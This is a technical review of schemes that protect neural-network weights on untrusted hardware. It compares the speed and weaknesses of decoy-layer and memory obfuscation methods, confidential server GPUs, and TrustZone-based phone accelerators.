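Finding the decoys by testing every possible arrangement would take around 175,000 years, according to an estimate in an appendix to the Phantom paper. With 18 decoys among 36 real layers, there are about 43 trillion arrangements, and testing each one takes 129 milliseconds.

The estimate assumes that the adversary can't tell a decoy from a real layer. But the experiments used fine-tuned ImageNet models as victims, and Phantom leaves their weights unchanged. Every real layer except the final classifier should therefore closely resemble a layer of the public checkpoint, while the decoys resemble nothing in it. An adversary could compare the 54 layers with the checkpoint one by one, without trying any arrangements. Kernel size alone may reveal some decoys. VGG-16 uses only kernels of size 3, so a convolution of size 5 or 7 must be fake.

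In one place, the paper describes the TEE as masking the weights too, which would complicate the comparison. However, its procedure masks only the data, and its fine-tuning tests give the adversary the weights. *MirageNet*, which hides decoy kernels among real ones, at least assumes an adversary who knows the model's public counterpart.

In a model trained from scratch, an adversary couldn't identify the decoys just by recording the GPU's operations, because the GPU computes both real and decoy results and fresh pads hide which ones the TEE passes on. But an adversary who departs from the protocol could add a large number to one layer's output and check whether the network's answer changes. If it never does, the TEE is discarding that layer's output. This attack takes a few inferences per layer, and Phantom has no check on the GPU's results, such as Freivalds' test, that would catch it. Bai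 and colleagues report neither this attack nor a comparison with the public checkpoint.

### Phantom's running time

The table shows how long ResNet-18 took to process a batch of 100 images. The newer machine had an SGX2 server processor and an NVIDIA A40 GPU, and the older one had an SGX1 desktop processor and a GTX 1080 Ti.

| Configuration | Newer machine | Older machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected GPU | 2.5 ms | 4.7 ms |
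| Everything in the TEE | 34.3 ms | 492.7 ms |
| TEESlice | 17.4 ms | 342.0 ms |
| Phantom, decoys throughout | 37.1 ms | 543.1 ms |
| Phantom, decoys in three places | 11.3 ms | 196.1 ms |

With decoys in three places, Phantom took 35% less time than TEESlice on the newer machine but 4.5 times as long as the unprotected GPU. With decoys throughout the network, it was slower than running everything in the TEE. Phantom spent most of its time moving data between the TEE and the GPU on the newer machine (57%) and computing in the TEE on the older one (74%). Preparing a protected network took 18 to 38 hours on one NVIDIA A6000.

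### MirrorNet and TBNet

Phantom's TEE sends data back to the GPU after every selection. MirrorNet and TBNet avoid this by running a second network inside the TEE and letting data flow only from the GPU to the TEE.

In the earlier design, *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the ordinary processor runs a network with the original architecture. A thin companion network in the TEE, with one to four channels per layer, receives part of each layer's output. The TEE adds the two networks' class scores and returns only the answer. The owner trains both networks together from random weights so that the exposed network performs poorly on its own.

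The accuracy gap between the exposed network and the full system depends on the companion's size. With four channels in the companion, the exposed VGG-7 scored 73.3% on CIFAR-10 and the full system 91.9%. For the larger VGG-16, the figures were 86.1% and 94.7%, so the protection is weaker for larger networks, which most need a faster processor. With one channel, the exposed version of each network was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the full system. On a Raspberry Pi, the protection added 1.0% to the running time of VGG-7 and 0.5% to that of VGG-16, but the tiny LeNet-5 took a third longer.

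Liu, Luo and colleagues argue that an adversary would have to retrain the exposed network from scratch, but they didn't test this. Their preliminary experiment suggests that less training might be enough. After they removed the last layer of a LeNet-5, training a new one on 1% of the dataset restored the network's accuracy within 20 epochs. Since a companion with at most four channels per layer is enough to correct the exposed VGG-16, the exposed layers must already do most of the computation needed for a correct answer. An adversary could record those layers' outputs, query the system for labels and train a replacement for the companion.

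TBNet, the successor by Liu and colleagues, also tries to hide the original architecture, which MirrorNet leaves in plain view:

1. The victim becomes the exposed branch, and the owner creates a hidden branch with the same architecture.
2. The owner trains the two together. The output of each exposed layer goes into the TEE, which adds it to the output of the matching hidden layer.
3. The owner removes the least important 10% of the channels from both branches and retrains them, and repeats this until accuracy drops too far.
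4. The exposed branch goes back to its state before the last round of pruning, so it has more channels than the hidden one. The TEE ignores the outputs that it doesn't need.

The results on the two CIFAR datasets were:

| Network and dataset | Original | TBNet | Exposed branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG18, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 69.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 10.0% |
| VGG18, CIFAR-100 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 42.6% |
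| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 69.5% | 20.3% |

The exposed ResNet20 does worst because it lacks skip connections, which exist only in the hidden branch. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the exposed VGG18 on between 1% and 100% of the training data. With all of the data, it reached 65.6% on CIFAR-100, still below TBNet's 68.4%. But an adversary with the whole training set has little need to steal a model. The results for smaller amounts of data don't show how much the exposed weights helped, because there is no black-box baseline.

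TBNet protects its accuracy better than MirrorNet mainly because the TEE holds a nearly complete classifier. When Liu and colleagues discarded the exposed branch and retrained the hidden one on CIFAR-10, it lost only 3.7 percentage points of accuracy for VGG18 and 2.9 for ResNet20. The TEE therefore still does much of the computation, so TBNet is only slightly faster than running the original network in the TEE. It takes 1.96 seconds per image instead of 2.40 for VGG18, and 3.27 instead of 3.74 for ResNet20. The TEE's memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.45. These tests ran on a Raspberry Pi without a GPU. A GPU would speed up only the exposed branch.

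The difference between the two architectures is also small. An adversary who knows the method knows that the hidden branch has the same types of layers and about 10% fewer channels. They can guess which channels are missing, because the exposed branch contains half of the importance scores that the owner used for pruning. Recording the traffic wouldn't confirm the guess, because the TEE receives every channel and selects the ones it needs internally. But an adversary could identify the missing channels by overwriting one channel at a time with large numbers, since the missing ones would never affect the answer. Liu and colleagues didn't report this test or an attempt to train a replacement for the hidden branch from the recorded traffic.

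### CloakLM

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers a different situation, in which a company serves its language model from rented GPUs in someone else's data centre. The paper assumes that the operating system, the GPU drivers and the software that runs the model can be trusted. The adversary is outside that software, and could be another customer's machine, a GPU on the same internal network, or a person who has attached a device to the bus between processor and GPU. It can copy the raw contents of GPU memory or record transfers, but doesn't know which part of the model each piece belongs to.

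Ordinary serving software makes this easy to work out. It loads the layers in order and puts each matrix in one continuous stretch of memory, so the raw copy shows where layers begin and end. CloakLM removes these regularities in three ways:

- It sends meaningless traffic over the bus, which slows down anyone copying the memory through it.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters each matrix over physical memory in pages of two megabytes, and can rearrange the pages from time to time.

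Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones. CloakLM changes only the translation within each matrix, so each matrix still appears to the software as one continuous block. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges backed by continuous physical memory fell from 91.4% to 2.4%.

This adversary is much weaker than the one in the rest of the literature, who owns the GPU and can log every operation. The log contains the virtual address and size of each matrix, so the owner can read the whole matrix in order wherever its pages are stored. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude anyone who can read the address translation or control the host. CloakLM would therefore not protect the weights on a user's own device.

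Jain and colleagues ran two tests against the adversary they do consider. In the first, the adversary had copied the GPU's memory, knew the architecture and had one input with its correct output. They tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave that output. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with it they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time. The second test emulated Hermes, an attack that reconstructs a network from bus traffic, by replaying software traces instead of using a physical device. Loading the layers in random order lowered the accuracy of the reconstructed two-class image classifier from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

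The bus traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would not stop an adversary with lasting access.

CloakLM added no measurable delay to individual steps of text generation on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. The bus traffic increased loading time by 9 seconds for a model with eight billion weights and by 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Each rearrangement of the pages took between 1.6 and 3 seconds. Jain and colleagues found that performance stayed stable with one rearrangement every 1,500 steps. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, a 1.6-second pause at that interval adds about 3.5% to generation time.

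The first test has the same gap as Phantom's estimate. The 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, but an adversary with the public checkpoint doesn't have to search through them because CloakLM doesn't alter the weights. In most matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, a two-megabyte page holds 256 complete weight vectors, and fine-tuning would leave each of them within a few degrees of its public counterpart. The whole model fills about 7,700 pages. Comparing the first 4,096 numbers of every page with the start of every two-megabyte piece of the checkpoint takes some 240 billion multiplications, which a current GPU can do in less than a second. If the matrices don't each start on a new page, the adversary also has to try different offsets. Jain and colleagues don't report such a test. A model trained from scratch would be safer, since the adversary would have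 to work out the page order from the private weights alone.

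## What the protection costs, and GPUs with their own trusted environment

Obfuscation leaves the TEE little arithmetic to do, but the protected model can still run slowly. In a 2026 prototype, the GPU's computing took less than 1% of the running time, and nearly all the rest went to data transfer and work inside the TEE. On some hardware, the owner can avoid this by putting the accelerator inside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs can run language models this way with 1–3% lower throughput if the software is well configured, and two research systems do something similar with the accelerators in phone chips.

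### Where the time goes

Zhou and colleagues timed one block of BERT-base under three obfuscation methods, with an input of 768 tokens. The table shows the combined time in milliseconds for the block's attention and feed-forward halves.

| Phase | ArrowCloak | All four older operations | Two-sided mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 67 | 62 | 139 |
| Computing on the GPU | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving data between TEE and GPU | 390 | 321 | 312 |
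| Recovery in the TEE | 461 | 467 | 447 |
| Total | 923 | 856 | 903 |

At this speed, the 12 blocks of BERT-base would take about 11 seconds to process one text. But the prototype ran Python inside an SGX enclave and exchanged data with the GPU over sockets, which programs normally use to communicate over a network, so its timings show where such a system spends its time but not how fast a well-built one could run. If each number takes four bytes, about 100 megabytes pass between the enclave and the GPU per block, which means the prototype moved about 0.3 gigabytes a second. An ordinary link to a current server GPU moves about 50 gigabytes a second.

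The attention half accounts for nearly two-thirds of ArrowCloak's total. BERT-base computes 12 tables of attention scores per block, each with 768 by 768 entries here. Together they contain 12 times as many numbers as the block's input, and the TEE has to receive all of them, compute the softmax, and send the results back.

The total times are too close to rank the three disguises by speed. All three send about the same amount of data, yet the transfer took 70 milliseconds longer with ArrowCloak than with the four older operations, which is more than the difference between their totals. Disguising probably does take longer with two-sided mixing, because the TEE has to mix every new input as well as the weights.

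The next table puts together their times for each transformation alone on a 768-by-768 layer.

| Transformation | Applying it (ms) | Undoing it (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank mask, rank 1 | 1.04 | 3.05 |
| Shuffle | 3.96 | 4.12 |
| Low-rank mask, rank 2 | 1.04 | 5.93 |
| Sparse mask | 1.01 | 7.43 |
| Low-rank mask, rank 4 | 1.00 | 9.51 |
| Mixing pairs of columns | 10.97 | 11.61 |

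Undoing even a simple scaling took more than three times as long as the matrix product on the GPU. Zhou and colleagues did not include two-sided mixing, which by construction takes twice as long as mixing the columns alone.

These times explain only part of the recovery phase in the first table. ArrowCloak uses a rank-1 mask, a scaling and a shuffle, which take 8 milliseconds to undo. The outputs of a block's six weight matrices are together nine times as large as this layer's output, which suggests roughly 70 milliseconds for the block, but the measured time was 461 milliseconds. The remainder presumably includes the softmax, normalisation and activation functions, which the TEE has to run whatever the disguise. In this prototype, a simpler disguise would therefore have saved little time. The correction's share of the running time depends on the implementation, though, and was 41% in the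 tests by ArrowCloak's designers.

### Generating one token at a time

A model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so hundreds of tokens share each exchange between the TEE and the GPU. But it generates output one token at a time, so each new token needs its own exchanges in every layer.

If the TEE handles all the normalisations, softmaxes and activation functions, a standard transformer block takes six round trips:

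1. the query, key and value projections;
2. the attention scores;
3. the weighted sum of the values;
4. the output projection;
5. the first feed-forward matrix;
6. the second feed-forward matrix.

A model with 32 blocks, such as LLaMA-3 8B, then needs 192 round trips per token. Each carries only a few kilobytes when the text is short, so the delay in starting a transfer matters more than the speed of the link. At a tenth of a millisecond each, the round trips add 19 milliseconds per token. A graphics card that reads its memory at one terabyte a second takes about 16 milliseconds to read all the model's weights once, which is roughly how long it takes to generate a token without protection. The round trips alone would therefore more than double the time per token.

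A server can spread this delay over many users by generating a token for each of them in the same round trip, but a phone or laptop usually has one user. Designs such as TransLinkGuard and SLIM reduce the number of exchanges by letting the GPU run several operations in a row. The simulated version of TransLinkGuard still ran much slower than the stolen copy, which no longer needed the TEE.

Disguising weights can also rule out quantization, a common way of making models smaller and faster. Wang and colleagues, citing TSQP, note in TZ-LLM that most obfuscation schemes don't work with quantized models. This is a serious drawback on a phone, because storing weights as eight-bit integers halves the memory a model needs compared with the usual 16-bit format.

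### A GPU inside the trusted boundary

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's operating system can't read it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV provide such machines.

NVIDIA publishes few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. A model owner could use it as follows:

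1. The GPU starts up and checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret. From this they derive separate keys for commands and for data, which they use to protect traffic on the link between processor and GPU.
3. The GPU produces a signed report of its state. The signing key derives from an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine and the software it loaded. Checking such reports from a distance is called remote attestation.
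4. The owner's server checks both reports and sends the virtual machine the key to the encrypted model. The virtual machine decrypts the model and sends it over the protected link to the GPU, which stores it in a protected region of its memory.

The weights are stored unencrypted in GPU memory because the GPU has to calculate with them. Hardware controls stop the rest of the machine from reading that region. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting the memory would slow down every access too much, and warn that someone who probed the chips directly could still read the weights. Gu and colleagues treat such probing as outside NVIDIA's threat model. The memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy it.

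Since the GPU holds the true weights, the TEE has nothing to correct, and the GPU can run all the layers without returning data to the processor between them.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and that earlier studies of Hopper GPUs found slowdowns of at most a few percent for work that stayed on the GPU. The slowdown comes from the link between the GPU and the virtual machine, which, unlike an ordinary link, can't overlap transfers with other work.

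Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how the protection affects the performance of complete models. They ran each workload with the protection on and off on the same machine, which had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% |
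| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | mostly under 1% |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The large loss in the first row comes from copying tokens. The serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode this copy made the GPU wait. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the delay.

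Each command that the processor sends to the GPU also took longer, about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In one test, a generation step needed around 185 commands, and the added delay reduced output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Systems with several GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them, which takes 10–18% of the bandwidth. The effect was largest when the model wrote short answers to long prompts, where the loss reached about 14%.

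Frequent exchanges with the processor are also the main cause of delay in obfuscation, but an obfuscation scheme can't remove them all by recording commands in advance, because the TEE must do part of the calculation before the GPU can continue. Partly for this reason, MOSAIC, the system with cryptographic masks, appears to generate at most about five tokens a second with a 72-billion-weight model.

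Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells in this market, and they didn't examine whether the protection holds. However, their comparison is well controlled, and they note that NVIDIA reports similarly small losses. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found 10–20% more latency, and say that most inference still runs without confidential computing. Differences in software settings could plausibly explain the gap between the two sets of figures, since they affect the result so much. Loading a model also takes longer, because the encrypted link moved only 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second in Asad and Grunseid's tests, but the model loads only once per start.

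### Bringing a phone's accelerator into the trusted world

Phones have no equivalent of a confidential server GPU, but many have a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks. Arm TrustZone divides a phone's hardware into a normal world, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure world, which serves as the TEE. It can assign devices and memory regions to either world, so in principle the whole model could run in the secure world using the NPU.

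Two practical problems have made it hard to run large language models in a phone's TEE. TrustZone can protect only a few continuous regions of memory, and an eight-bit model with eight billion weights needs about eight gigabytes. On a test board with 16 gigabytes of memory, half of it in use, clearing that much continuous space took 6.4 seconds. Ordinary apps also need the NPU, so phones leave it in the normal world, outside the TEE. Without the NPU, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt in the TEE.

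TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, shares the NPU between the two worlds. The full driver, about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal world and handles scheduling and power. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the TEE. When a protected job is due, the small driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, checks that the job is the expected one and runs it. To shorten the wait for memory, TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the later layers while the earlier ones run.

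*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves the memory problem differently. A small trusted program below the operating system controls which pages of memory the normal world can access. It can hide any page, so the protected memory doesn't have to be contiguous, and the operating system can request pages back when other apps need them. Setting aside eight gigabytes took 0.57 seconds.

Both groups measured their systems on development boards with an eight-core processor and an NPU that performs about six trillion operations a second.

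| Measurement | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of generating text, compared with no protection | 1.3–4.9% lower | 0.6–6.3% lower |
| Time to the first token | 5–28% longer than an unprotected model loaded from storage | 2.4 times faster than an optimised TrustZone design |
| Effect on other apps | Up to 6.7% slower while the model reads a prompt | 97.2% of normal performance |

TZ-LLM's delay before the first token looks small partly because the unprotected model it was compared with also had to load from storage. Compared with a model already in memory, TZ-LLM took several times as long to start answering short chat messages. Keeping some of the weights in protected memory between requests shortens this delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

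TZ-LLM still reveals the sizes of the weight arrays and the duration of each NPU job to the normal world. This could help an adversary work out the architecture, but it doesn't expose the weights.

### Choosing between them

The options differ in the hardware they need and in what the owner has to trust.

| Option | Hardware | Adversary | Speed | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight obfuscation | A CPU with a TEE and any GPU | Reads everything outside the TEE but usually follows the protocol | ArrowCloak: 42–50% longer than Slalom | The TEE and the disguise, which recent attacks have often broken |
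| Confidential GPU | Recent NVIDIA server GPUs and a matching processor | Controls the host's software and can tamper with the link | 1–3% less throughput if well configured | The processor's TEE and NVIDIA's hardware and firmware |
| NPU in the secure world | Phone-type chips with modified system software | Controls the phone's operating system | Text generation 1–6% slower | TrustZone and the trusted system software |

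For a bank that runs a supplier's model in its own data centre, a confidential GPU is a better choice than obfuscating the weights, if the bank is willing to buy the hardware. It is faster, accepts finished models without retraining and resists a host that breaks the protocol. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe such private deployments as common in finance, healthcare and government. Cloud customers can rent the hardware, for example through Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

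Obfuscation remains the only way to run an existing model using the full speed of an accelerator that can't join the trusted boundary. This covers consumer graphics cards, older server GPUs, many edge devices, and phones whose maker won't change the system software. FlexServe requires the phone's maker to sign its trusted program and install a monitor beneath the operating system, which an independent app developer can't do. An obfuscation scheme also needs permission to run a program in the TEE, but it doesn't have to change the accelerator's driver or the system's memory management.

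An owner in this position has alternatives to obfuscation, each with a drawback. A small model may run fast enough entirely inside the CPU's TEE. An owner with the training data can build a model like TEESlice's, with a public backbone and private slices. An owner who can accept a network connection can keep the model on a server.

It is unclear whether any commercial product uses this kind of weight obfuscation. The published measurements come from research prototypes, and a company that used such a scheme might not announce it. The protection commonly used in practice seems to be much weaker. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected, while others encrypted the model file but exposed the unencrypted weights in memory when the model ran.

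### When the adversary owns the machine

All of these options depend on the security of the TEE. In an obfuscation scheme, an adversary who can read the TEE's memory gets the keys and can recover the exact weights, however strong the obfuscation is. In a confidential GPU system, the virtual machine handles the model before the GPU receives it, so an adversary who breaks the virtual machine can also get the weights.

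Researchers regularly find flaws in TEEs. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on weaknesses in AMD SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, and four on Intel TDX, most of them from 2024 or later. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with firmware and microcode updates. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which attackers used side channels to recover the weights of neural networks inside TEEs. TZ-LLM and FlexServe, like most obfuscation schemes, exclude side-channel attacks from their threat models. They also exclude physical attacks, which matters because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

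These exclusions are easier to accept in a cloud data centre than on a customer's premises. A cloud company has a reputation to lose, controls who can touch its machines and has reason to install updates. An adversary who owns the machine can keep it for years, attach equipment to it and put off updates until someone publishes a usable attack. Attestation lets the model's owner refuse to send a key to a machine whose reported software is out of date, but the owner can't take back a model that the machine has already decrypted.
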